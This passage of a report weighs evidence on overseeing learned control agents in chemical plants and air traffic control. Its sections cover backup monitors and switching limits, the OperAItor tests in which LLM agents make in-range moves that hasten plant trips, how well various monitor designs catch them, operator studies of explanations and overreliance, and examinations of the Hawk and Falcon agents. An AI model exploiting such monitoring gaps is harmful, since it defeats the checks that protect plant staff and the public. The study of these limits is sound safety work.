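Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 operational pilots about the system for a 2016 paper, and found that trust varied with the situation, the pilot's own characteristics and what the pilot had learned about the system. They also interviewed F-16 pilots during its first year in the field and published the results in 2017. These pilots generally trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, and its record of saving lives added to their trust. The researchers were surprised to hear from pilots that activations had not harmed reputations. A display cue that shows an activation approaching might also change how pilots fly, so a limit could influence behaviour before it acts.

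These findings concern pilots whose own flying the system overrides. Operators who watch a monitor override an agent may react differently, particularly if they can't see why the monitor intervened. Auto GCAS also has an unusually clear purpose, since all pilots want to avoid hitting the ground, but a plant's staff may well disagree about whether a tank at 84 per cent required intervention.

In a plant, engineers can at least stop control from passing back and forth between the agent and the backup. If the backup takes over at 84 per cent and returns control at 83.9, the two may alternate every few seconds. If it waits until the level falls to 75, the agent is out of use for longer, but the operator sees one handover instead of dozens. Each handover is also worth investigating, because the agent has come closer to the limit than it should have.

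### Google's cooling plants

Google has used a learned controller within rule-based limits to run the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in its data centres. At first, software from its AI subsidiary DeepMind only gave operators recommendations, but in 2018 the two companies announced that it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the program picks the best combination that satisfies a set of safety constraints. The local control system then checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them. Operators can take over at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules.

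Google and DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. The figure is their own, and an overheated server room is much less dangerous than a burst column. The precedent is still useful because a company handed over continuous control of large physical equipment without first making the networks interpretable.

It also shows that cautious limits reduce the agent's benefits. The developers deliberately kept the software to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, and acknowledged that this gave up some of the savings. On the tank, allowing for one-minute checks and a sensor that may read 5 points low reduces the takeover level from 84 to 77. If the most profitable level is 80, the agent can never hold the tank there. Operators can also reduce the benefits gradually, as at the refinery Boder describes, where they tightened the limits until the optimiser had no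 room left to make changes.

A better monitor can recover part of the loss. If the flow into the tank can't change quickly, the monitor can use the actual rate of rise instead of the worst case. At half a percentage point a minute, a backup that needs 3 minutes could wait until the level reaches 88.5 per cent. A more accurate sensor or a faster valve would also let the engineer raise the threshold. The developers at ENEOS kept the controller's output within the range the equipment could tolerate, and that range evidently still allowed a large saving in steam.

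### Permitted moves that make things worse

Limits on individual settings can't guarantee a good result, because a setting may be harmless in one state and harmful in another. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. Language-model agents could change the targets of eight control loops within fixed ranges, adjust the feed rate, start spare pumps, and request emergency cooling or a release of gas. They couldn't bypass any of the 11 interlocks or change the values that trip them.

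In one run, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began leaking at minute 10. The agent lowered the target for the drum's level, staying within its permitted range. The control loop then drew liquid out faster, and an interlock stopped the plant at about minute 23. Without the agent, the plant would have run until about minute 46. The agent therefore cut the time available for fixing the leak from about 36 minutes to about 13.

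In another run, a hydrogen vent was losing capacity. An agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target, and each request passed the checks on format and range. The drum ran low and the plant stopped at about minute 237, when the vent was already working again.

A monitor can look for this by forecasting the effect of each proposal, so Vyas and Mercangöz compared several checks that a proposal had to pass. In one, the same language model reviewed the proposal. Another simulated the next 30 minutes. A set of written rules checked whether the proposal cited real plant data, named the hazard, stayed within the agent's authority and followed the operating procedure. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a stop.

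| Agent's model | No further check | Second review by the same model | 30-minute forecast | Written rules | Rules and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

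For the agent that could intervene every five minutes, rules and forecasts both cut the stops from nine to about five. For most agents that acted only at new events, the checks made little difference. The researchers ran each case once, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. In four of the five rows, the second review either didn't help or made the results worse, as one would expect of a monitor that misses the same problems as the agent.

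With written rules in place, Llama 3.2 3B went from 13 stops to seven, but blocking bad moves can't explain all of that improvement. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the agent did nothing without the rules but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes with them. Blocking commands can't make an idle agent act. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record, and getting feedback on it, steered the small model towards a usable command.

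The forecasts came from an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the monitor worked. No real plant could offer either advantage. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped about seven minutes later. Detecting that fault took two minutes in a separate test, and an average decision by Qwen3 8B with rules and forecast took six and a half minutes, so on a running plant the decision would have come too late. Faster hardware would help, but fixed logic has to provide the protection against a hazard this quick.

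All four models are small, and larger ones might do better. But in extra trials on six difficult cases, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes kept proposing to pump more liquid back to the column while the drum was draining, even though they had the relevant readings.

### Hazards nobody listed

The tank's switching rule limits only the level. If the contents react when they stand too long, an agent could fill the tank slowly, never come near 84 per cent, and still let the contents overheat. A shield has the same gap because it blocks only actions that lead to a state someone has declared unsafe. Similarly, according to TechTarget, software agents that supervise other agents still need people to decide which rules matter.

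Defenders can reply that plants already depend on such lists. Engineers work out the hazards in a HAZOP and install interlocks that act regardless of who or what opened the valve, and an operator can also do something the team never considered. This reply is partly right, but operators share habits and training that keep them away from most strange combinations of settings. An agent that optimizes for profit has no such habits and may operate in the very conditions that nobody examined. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the agent close to conditions the plant has already run in, though this further reduces performance.

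An agent can also make an accident more likely by triggering an interlock too often. Suppose an interlock fails once in 100 demands. If operators cause one demand in ten years, the plant can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. If an agent pushes the process to the same limit every month, the expected interval falls to about eight years, even though the interlock is as reliable as before. The monitor around an agent therefore has to act well before the interlock does, and engineers should switch the agent off if the interlock trips more often than it did under the operators.

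## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

When an agent only gives advice, the operator takes the place of the monitor and must accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Supporters of post-hoc explanations expect operators to do this better when they can see the agent's reasons. Researchers have tested this on air traffic controllers, plant operators and students. Many researchers measured how often people accepted the advice or how much they liked it, but neither measure shows whether people made better decisions.

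Suppose an agent on the distillation tower makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, the operators accept 70 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Explanations could change this in two ways:

| | Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
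| No explanation | 63 | 7 | 10 % |
| Explanations make operators accept 85 per cent of everything | 76.5 | 8.5 | 10 % |
| Explanations help operators tell right from wrong | 76.5 | 4 | 5 % |

If operators accept more advice, whether right or wrong, an average of 1.5 more wrong moves get through. If each right move saves €200, the 13.5 extra right moves save €2,700, so the plant loses money overall once a wrong move costs more than €1,800. An experiment in which all the advice is right can't distinguish this harmful kind of explanation from the useful kind, because both raise the acceptance of right advice to 85 per cent.

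Besides reported trust and acceptance, researchers can measure understanding (whether people know what the agent is doing and why) and task performance (how well the plant runs or the aircraft stay separated). These four measures can give conflicting results. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a student at a simulated chemical plant who ignored the AI's advice and failed the task. The student then gave the AI a higher trust score than another student who had relied on it did, perhaps because the failure made the advice look good in hindsight.

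### Advice that resembles the controller's own

The European project MAHALO tested explanations alongside a rival idea, that people accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done themselves. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers each supervised an agent through 18 short runs. In every run, the agent detected a conflict between two aircraft and advised a new heading for one of them.

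The advice came from one of three sources. Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, and group advice came from a network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from a reinforcement-learning program that did not use controllers' preferences and tried to keep the aircraft apart with the smallest detour. The researchers combined each source with three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level also included a short text giving the distance the agent aimed to leave between the aircraft.

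The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, controllers responded slightly worse to advice with more explanation. The source of the advice did matter, but not in the same way everywhere:

| Site and traffic scenario | Distance the optimised advice aimed for | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
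|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

Part of the inconsistency probably arose because the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train a network on each controller, so the researchers built the advice from patterns in those solutions. Most controllers had also varied in how they solved the same conflict. In Italy's scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own preference than the advice modelled on them. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run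 and involved a small turn, whereas in Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and left a much wider gap.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) draws on MAHALO and a sister project to conclude that advice is most beneficial when it closely matches the controller's preferences and comes with little explanation. The table only partly supports this, since the Italian controllers agreed most with advice that ignored their preferences.

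The averages may also hide a useful effect. Westin and colleagues split the controllers by whether the distance they usually left between aircraft was close to the target in the optimised advice. In Italy's scenario B, with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the target typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The researchers suggest that when the text states the target distance, a controller can immediately see that it is not the one she wants. An explanation that leads people to change advice they have a reason to dislike is useful, even though it lowers acceptance.

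This pattern needs confirming on more people, because the groups had only seven or nine members each. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four scenarios also allowed up to 84 comparisons, about four of which would look significant by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant results, one of which was in the opposite direction.

MAHALO is good evidence that these explanations did not make professional controllers noticeably more willing to accept workable advice, though 32 people are too few to rule out a small effect. It provides little evidence about whether explanations help controllers catch errors, because Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately wrong advice, and the Italian controllers could change a recommendation but had no button to reject it. The task was also simpler than real control, with one conflict per run, no radio and an agent that handled the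 routine work.

### Explanations that take time to read

The sister project, ARTIMATION, gave people more elaborate explanations, but the most experienced participants wanted none. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. The advice they received came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters sets of flight paths and keeps the best ones. This is not a learned model, but users have just as much trouble seeing why it chose a particular solution.

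Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic with a conflict developing, studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would choose. One display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. Another added a heat map of the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored. A third was a storyboard that presented the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and how long the controller could wait before acting.

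All 11 experts said they preferred the display without an explanation, because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it for future use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. The explanations didn't seem to improve people's sense of why the algorithm had chosen its solution. On hard conflicts, the average rating for understanding the reason was 3.44 out of 5 with every display. On easy ones, it was 4.33 both without an explanation and with the heat map, and 4.22 with the storyboard. Reported trust did not differ significantly between the displays either.

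Familiarity may account for some of this, since the plain display looked most like the tools controllers already use. Hurter and colleagues report no scores for the solutions participants drew. They measured performance by asking whether participants thought the tool would make them faster or more accurate, so ARTIMATION shows what controllers want but not whether they decided better. They don't describe giving participants deliberately wrong advice.

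The experts complained that the heat map covered information on the radar screen, and that studying a storyboard could distract them from the rest of the traffic. Some worried about accepting a solution that was not their own, because they might not recover quickly if it went wrong. Several thought the richer displays would suit training, where they could compare approaches and discuss them afterwards.

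Spanish air traffic staff gave similar answers in a third project, TAPAS. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two three-day simulation exercises. In one, staff planned the next day's traffic with a tool that resolved overloads by delaying flights. A neural network chose the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate it supplied the explanations. The planners considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes obscure, and said the tool gave more detail than they would consult during work. They compared the tool with CASA, the EUROCONTROL algorithm that already allocates delays. They trust CASA because it resolves the overloads, even though it is a black box to them.

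In the other exercise, controllers handled live conflicts with a tool that gave no reasons for its choices. It listed the aircraft involved, the time left, the severity of the conflict and a ranking of possible instructions. The controllers said this was enough, because they could usually understand a conflict from experience and had little time to read more. They wanted one recommended solution by default, with the others available on request.

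In both exercises, participants valued explanations while learning the system but mostly stopped looking at them once they understood its approach. They found it more useful to see the effect of a proposed solution before deciding. Forecasts like those Kim and colleagues produced for their water tanks would show that effect better than a list of influential inputs.

Of the three projects, only TAPAS tested a deliberate malfunction. In some runs, the software resolved conflicts by itself and then malfunctioned while the controller was monitoring it. The controllers noticed every time and solved the remaining conflicts themselves. This is reassuring, but Valle and colleagues don't give the number of runs or participants, and they point out that well-trained controllers could be expected to notice. A malfunction may also be easier to spot than a plausible but wrong recommendation. The researchers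 did not compare the same tool with and without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

### Operators who read importance as cause

Plant operators usually have more time than air traffic controllers, so time pressure may hinder them less. In *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024) visited eight control-room operators at a copper mine and six at a paper mill. A learned model forecast the copper concentration in flotation at the mine and the Kappa number, which measures the quality of the pulping, at the mill. The screen showed the forecast, the accuracy of earlier forecasts, and a matrix of the weight the model gave each input at each time.

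Most operators did not understand the matrix at first, but it led them to look at the most heavily weighted sensors first, which helps on a screen with dozens of signals. Those who knew little about AI often assumed that an important input caused the predicted change. This made the matrix baffling at the mill, where one of the important inputs for forecasting Kappa was Kappa itself. The recent value of a slow process is a good guide to the next one, but a measurement can't cause its own change. At the mine, the model also used the day of the month, and operators couldn't see how that was related to copper.

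They misread other parts of the screen too. Some mistook the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts for the range in which the process should stay. The model only made forecasts, but most believed that it adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it was already changing the process. An operator who believes that the software is correcting a problem has a reason to leave it alone, so this mistake could be more dangerous than having no explanation.

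Zhang and colleagues conclude that feature importance alone was not enough. To judge a forecast, the operators looked for a familiar pattern across several sensors, as they do every day by plotting them together. The screen made this difficult because they had to scroll between sensors and remember the values. Plotting the relevant sensors side by side might have helped more than any importance score. The interviews are strong evidence about how real operators can misread an attribution, but not about their decisions, because nobody had to act on a forecast, there was no comparison without explanations, and the researchers don't mention deliberately including wrong forecasts.

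One recent experiment compared advice with and without explanations, but it is too small to settle the question. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) tested three press-line operators at a car-industry plant. They dealt with the same four machine faults on two versions of a simulated control panel. One version showed only warnings and error codes. The other added the cause of the warning, the system's confidence and a recommended repair.

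Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness of the situation with the fuller version, but he presents the work as exploratory, gives no response times or accuracy scores, and did not run a statistical test. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because an operator who is told what to repair may well do better than one who sees an error code, whether or not the cause is explained. To isolate the effect of the explanation, both versions would have to include the same recommendation.

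### Faster decisions at a simulated plant

Abbas and colleagues had participants run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and measured both what happened to the plant and what the participants thought. In each of three scenarios, a piece of equipment failed. In one, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank stopped working, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure dropped too far.

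*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment, which had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups. Two groups had procedures on paper, one of them with the alarms ranked by importance. The third group had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had them on screen with AI advice. Abbas and colleagues compare the last two groups, which had 47 members in total.

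The advice came from two programs. A probabilistic model, built by experts, identified the fault and selected the relevant steps of the procedure. If a step required a valve setting, a learned agent calculated it. The screen showed the agent's exact figure only if it fell within the probabilistic model's plausible range. Otherwise, it showed the range.

The students with AI support reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported less workload. But the final outcomes, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Situational awareness, meaning the students' grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, was lower in the group with AI support. The paper's abstract says that the AI increased awareness, but its results and discussion report the opposite.

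Some of the improvement follows from the study's design. The AI often identified a fault before the alarm sounded, so the students who had it could start earlier. The study measured accuracy by how closely a student's actions matched the operating manual, and the AI's advice was a shortened version of the manual's procedure. Both advantages are useful in a plant, but neither shows that the students judged the advice well. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as correct and counted departures from them as errors. A student who accepted every suggestion without thinking would therefore have scored very well, but doing so would be dangerous with an AI that was sometimes wrong.

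The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, because students got either both or neither. Those who rated the AI as more explainable tended to have better situational awareness, but this could equally be because students who understood the plant found the AI easier to follow.

In the hardest scenario, many alarms went off at once and the learned agent recommended cooling-system settings that kept rising and falling. The students with AI support became less accurate and reported a higher workload. Such changing recommendations may be useless to a person who has to enter each new value by hand, even if a valve could follow them automatically.

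Amazu and colleagues report that many students with access to the AI kept to the on-screen procedures. Others used the AI only when they realised they had no time for a full procedure. Some tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. The apparent conflicts lowered their trust in the AI even though its advice was based on the same procedures. Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and call up the advice when they need it. They base this recommendation on observation and did not test it.

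### Experiments that include wrong advice

Psychologists and computer scientists have run much larger experiments on everyday tasks, and many of these include wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which is the harmful pattern in the tower example.

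Readable models can have a similar problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested 3,800 people for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, and some could see its inputs and the weight it gave each one. They were better at predicting a simple model's output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. This is a warning against relying on operators to catch a readable agent's errors during a shift. It applies less to engineers who approve a readable controller, because they look for mistakes in the model itself rather than judge individual outputs.

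Two reviews suggest that these findings are fairly typical. In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier experiments and found that explanations had no effect on performance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and adding explanations did not significantly change this. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so it doesn't rule out that some explanations work.

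In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's route easy to check. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could find the exit themselves with hardly more effort. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that an explanation helps when it makes checking easier.

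How easily operators could check an explanation may also account for much of what happened in control rooms. An operator can check "The base level is at 42 per cent and falling" against a gauge in a few seconds. The operator cannot check an attribution of 6 points to the level and 4 to the feed rate in this way, because no instrument measures what the agent should have considered. In MAHALO, controllers could easily compare the text giving the target distance with their own habits, and this may have led some of them to change the advice. The ARTIMATION experts thought they would not have time to check a storyboard.

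People may also need prompting to check an AI's advice at all. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this on 199 people for *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for its answer or ask for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who received advice with an explanation. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a plant that chooses screens based on operators' preferences could choose a design that does less to reduce overreliance. Amazu and colleagues' recommendation to show advice only on request is similar to one of the designs tested.

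Most people in these experiments were recruited online, had little training and had nothing at stake. An experienced operator knows far more about her process than a volunteer knows about apartment prices, so she may catch errors that a volunteer would miss. But she also has alarms to deal with, and automation bias may keep her from looking closely. It's hard to say which effect is stronger without testing operators.

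Such a test would be feasible on a training simulator. If explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice from 70 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 40 wrong recommendations with explanations and 40 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. If one recommendation in ten were wrong, ten operators would each have to judge 40 recommendations with explanations and 40 without, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. But operators who meet a wrong recommendation every half hour will be more alert than those who meet one a year, so the test would probably overestimate how many errors operators catch at work.

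### An engineer with time to investigate

An operator has to judge each recommendation correctly when it appears. An engineer who reviews the agent before installation instead uses explanations to look for a fault that affects many decisions, which she needs to find only once.

Suppose the agent has learned to respond to the outdoor temperature, and one explanation in 20 shows this. An engineer who reads 200 explanations will see about ten that show it. If she has an even chance of noticing it each time, she will almost certainly notice it at least once (1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9 per cent). Even with a one-in-ten chance each time, she has about a 65 per cent chance of noticing it at least once. She can then vary the temperature in the simulator, confirm the fault and have the agent retrained, which protects every later shift. An operator with the same even chance would keep missing half of the affected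 recommendations. A false suspicion also takes the engineer an hour to check in the simulator, but it may lead an operator to reject a good move.

The calculation assumes that each explanation gives the engineer an independent chance to notice the fault. If she doesn't realize that the weather is irrelevant, she may miss the fault in all ten.

One small experiment suggests that explanations can help in this way. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who developed the explanation method LIME, deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016) reports that ten of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course trusted the classifier after seeing a set of its predictions, but only three did after seeing which parts of each image had influenced it. Snow is easy to spot in a picture,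 but a misleading pattern among 200 sensor signals would be much harder to spot.

Later studies were less encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Julius Adebayo and colleagues, 2020) found that people failed to identify defective image classifiers from attributions and relied mainly on whether the predictions looked right. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two common explanation tools. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Even a reviewer with professional training in machine learning may therefore misread an attribution.

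The air traffic projects offer only opinions as evidence that explanations help with work without time pressure. Controllers in ARTIMATION and TAPAS thought explanations would be useful in training, and the TAPAS planners also mentioned certification, which is not their own job. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explanations for tasks without tight time limits, and note that Europe's aviation safety agency now treats explainability for developers and for front-line staff separately. None of these projects gave process engineers a faulty agent and measured whether explanations helped them find the fault. Engineers could test this on their own staff by planting known faults in copies of an agent and giving explanations to only half of the reviewers.

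## A rule-based and an optimising agent judged by air traffic controllers

Professional examiners and air traffic controllers have judged two complete agents from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths for all the aircraft in a sector, the block of airspace that one controller handles. The comparison is between readable rules and a planner that is harder to read. It can't show whether rules are better than explainable machine learning, because Falcon was not fitted to data or trained by trial and error.

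### How the two agents choose instructions

Controllers direct aircraft mainly by telling pilots to change heading, level or speed. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the difficulty for AI agents is the number of possible instructions. Headings usually come in steps of 5 degrees, so there are 72 options, and an aircraft may have about 20 levels available. That gives 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft and about two million for a pair.

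Hawk narrows the choice with a decision tree and two sets of handwritten rules. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and the others then try to shorten each aircraft's path and the time it spends below its cruising level. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that the rules also draw on training materials and on discussions with instructors about how Hawk handled practice exercises.

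Falcon represents each aircraft's route as a series of points with a level at each. An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, generates a batch of varied routes, scores them for safety and efficiency, and generates the next batch around the best ones. An engineer can read Falcon's objectives, but to explain a particular turn, she would have to know why the alternatives scored worse. Model-predictive controllers in chemical plants can be puzzling for the same reason.

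### An examination written for trainees

New NATS trainees take a five-month course called Area Basic, which includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulated, fictional sector named Medway. Carvell and his colleagues at NATS and its partners held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to adapt the course for agents. Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute examination exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees.

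An instructor watches each run, grades four competencies on a four-point scale and writes a report justifying the grades. The competencies are safety (keeping aircraft separated), controlling (the technique of directing them), planning (for future traffic) and coordination (handing each aircraft to the next sector as agreed). A certified assessor then reads the reports from all three runs and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory rating in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small, isolated error seldom leads to failure, but repeated errors of the same kind may.

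The agents' version is easier than the trainees' in some ways. Agents send instructions as data, whereas trainees speak to someone playing the pilots, and the examiners don't grade agents on communication or human factors. The handover levels are set in advance, and testers can switch off the wind for an agent that can't allow for it. A pass would not qualify an agent to control real traffic, since people who pass Area Basic go on to advanced training.

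### Checking the simulator and the examiners

The agents took the examination in BluebirdDT, the project's simulator, so the researchers had to check that it presented the same problems as the college's. They replayed trainees' recorded instructions in BluebirdDT and compared the flight paths with the originals. In the three examination exercises, the average error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and no more than about 40 feet vertically. Instructors had advised that errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. Fewer than 8 per cent of the aircraft in any exercise exceeded those limits, and the researchers checked those aircraft individually.

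This is good evidence that the agents faced the intended exercises, but it compares one simulator with another. For real traffic, BluebirdDT has a separate model based on NATS's records of more than 20 million flights. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) tested this model's predictions on a week of actual descents by Boeing 737-800s. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for a standard industry model.

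To check whether instructors judged performance consistently, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 recorded scenarios, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The mean rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Randomly shuffled scores gave clearly lower correlations. Instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees, so the agents' unfamiliar style doesn't seem to have confused them.

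The researchers also report a value of 0.64 for Kendall's W, another measure of agreement. This adds little, because W follows from the mean rank correlation r and the number of instructors m:

W = [1 + (m − 1)·r] / m

For seven instructors and r = 0.59, the formula gives 0.65. Averaging seven instructors' scores would cancel out much of their disagreement, but only one instructor watches each run in the examination. A change of one grade on one run may therefore be due to the instructor rather than the agent. The written reports help because other people can check a specific complaint, such as an aircraft leaving at the wrong level, against the recording.

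### The grades

Both agents took the examination in January 2025, and a revised Hawk took it again in August. In the table, a pass means the assessor rated the agent satisfactory on that competency.

| Agent and date | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Revised Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

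In January, Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling on the individual runs, although neither satisfied the assessor. Hawk's rules came partly from experts, so its instructions looked more like the techniques the college teaches. Falcon tended to find highly optimised paths that lacked the order and repetition instructors look for. It did well in coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on every plan.

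The January results may understate what one of the methods can do. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with the air navigation industry's trade body, NATS researcher Richard Cannon said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could run in real time with the instructor. He considered the agent's design sound and blamed this limit for its failure in long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon did not name the agent, but if it was Falcon, its planning grade reflects slow code as well as any weakness in optimisation.

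### Separated but not safe

Neither agent failed safety because of a loss of separation, in which aircraft come too close. The assessor found none in any of Falcon's exercises, but did find several situations in which Falcon had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor noted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, which Hawk followed with headings to make it safe. Carvell and colleagues don't say which of Hawk's two examinations these comments describe.

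The college requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. It also teaches trainees to give instructions that will keep aircraft separated even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose one aircraft is cruising at 30,000 feet, and the pilot of another at 28,000 feet on a crossing path asks to climb to 34,000. If both aircraft continue as predicted, they will pass 6 nautical miles apart, so an immediate climb to 34,000 feet would be legal and efficient. But if the pilot responds late or the wind differs from the forecast, they may be only 4 nautical miles apart when the second aircraft passes through 30,000 feet.

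A well-trained controller first clears the second aircraft to 29,000 feet and allows the rest of the climb once the two have passed. If the radio fails in the meantime, the aircraft remain 1,000 feet apart. A shield works on the same principle. Controllers are so cautious because of the size of the prediction errors. An error of 566 feet a minute would use up the whole vertical separation within two minutes.

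An automatic count of separation losses would have given both agents a perfect score, but by the 3/n formula, 90 minutes without a loss is still compatible with one loss every half hour. The instructors' comments are more informative because they record six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes, or one every 15 minutes. Nobody has measured how often such a failure would lead to an actual loss of separation.

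### From written criticism to new rules

Hawk's improvement between January and August suggests that developers can turn written criticism into better rules. The first assessor's report on coordination described three aircraft that missed their exit levels, one by enough to affect two sectors above. The developers gave more priority to reaching exit levels efficiently, and in August every aircraft reached its level in all three exercises. The report on planning criticised short-term plans that did not always consider the wider traffic. The developers changed Hawk's logic to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the second report praised Hawk for both.

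The developers also made these changes without making another competency worse, which can happen when people edit a large set of rules. However, the test lasted only 90 minutes, and Carvell and colleagues describe just one set of three examination exercises. Hawk may have retaken the same exercises after its developers had read detailed reports of its mistakes in them, in which case the August grades may exaggerate how well it would do on new traffic.

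We also cannot tell how much the readability of the rules helped. Developers can turn criticism of an optimiser into a constraint or penalty too, and Falcon's good coordination grade shows that a constraint can be very effective. Falcon was not retested, so we do not know how much it would have improved over the same seven months.

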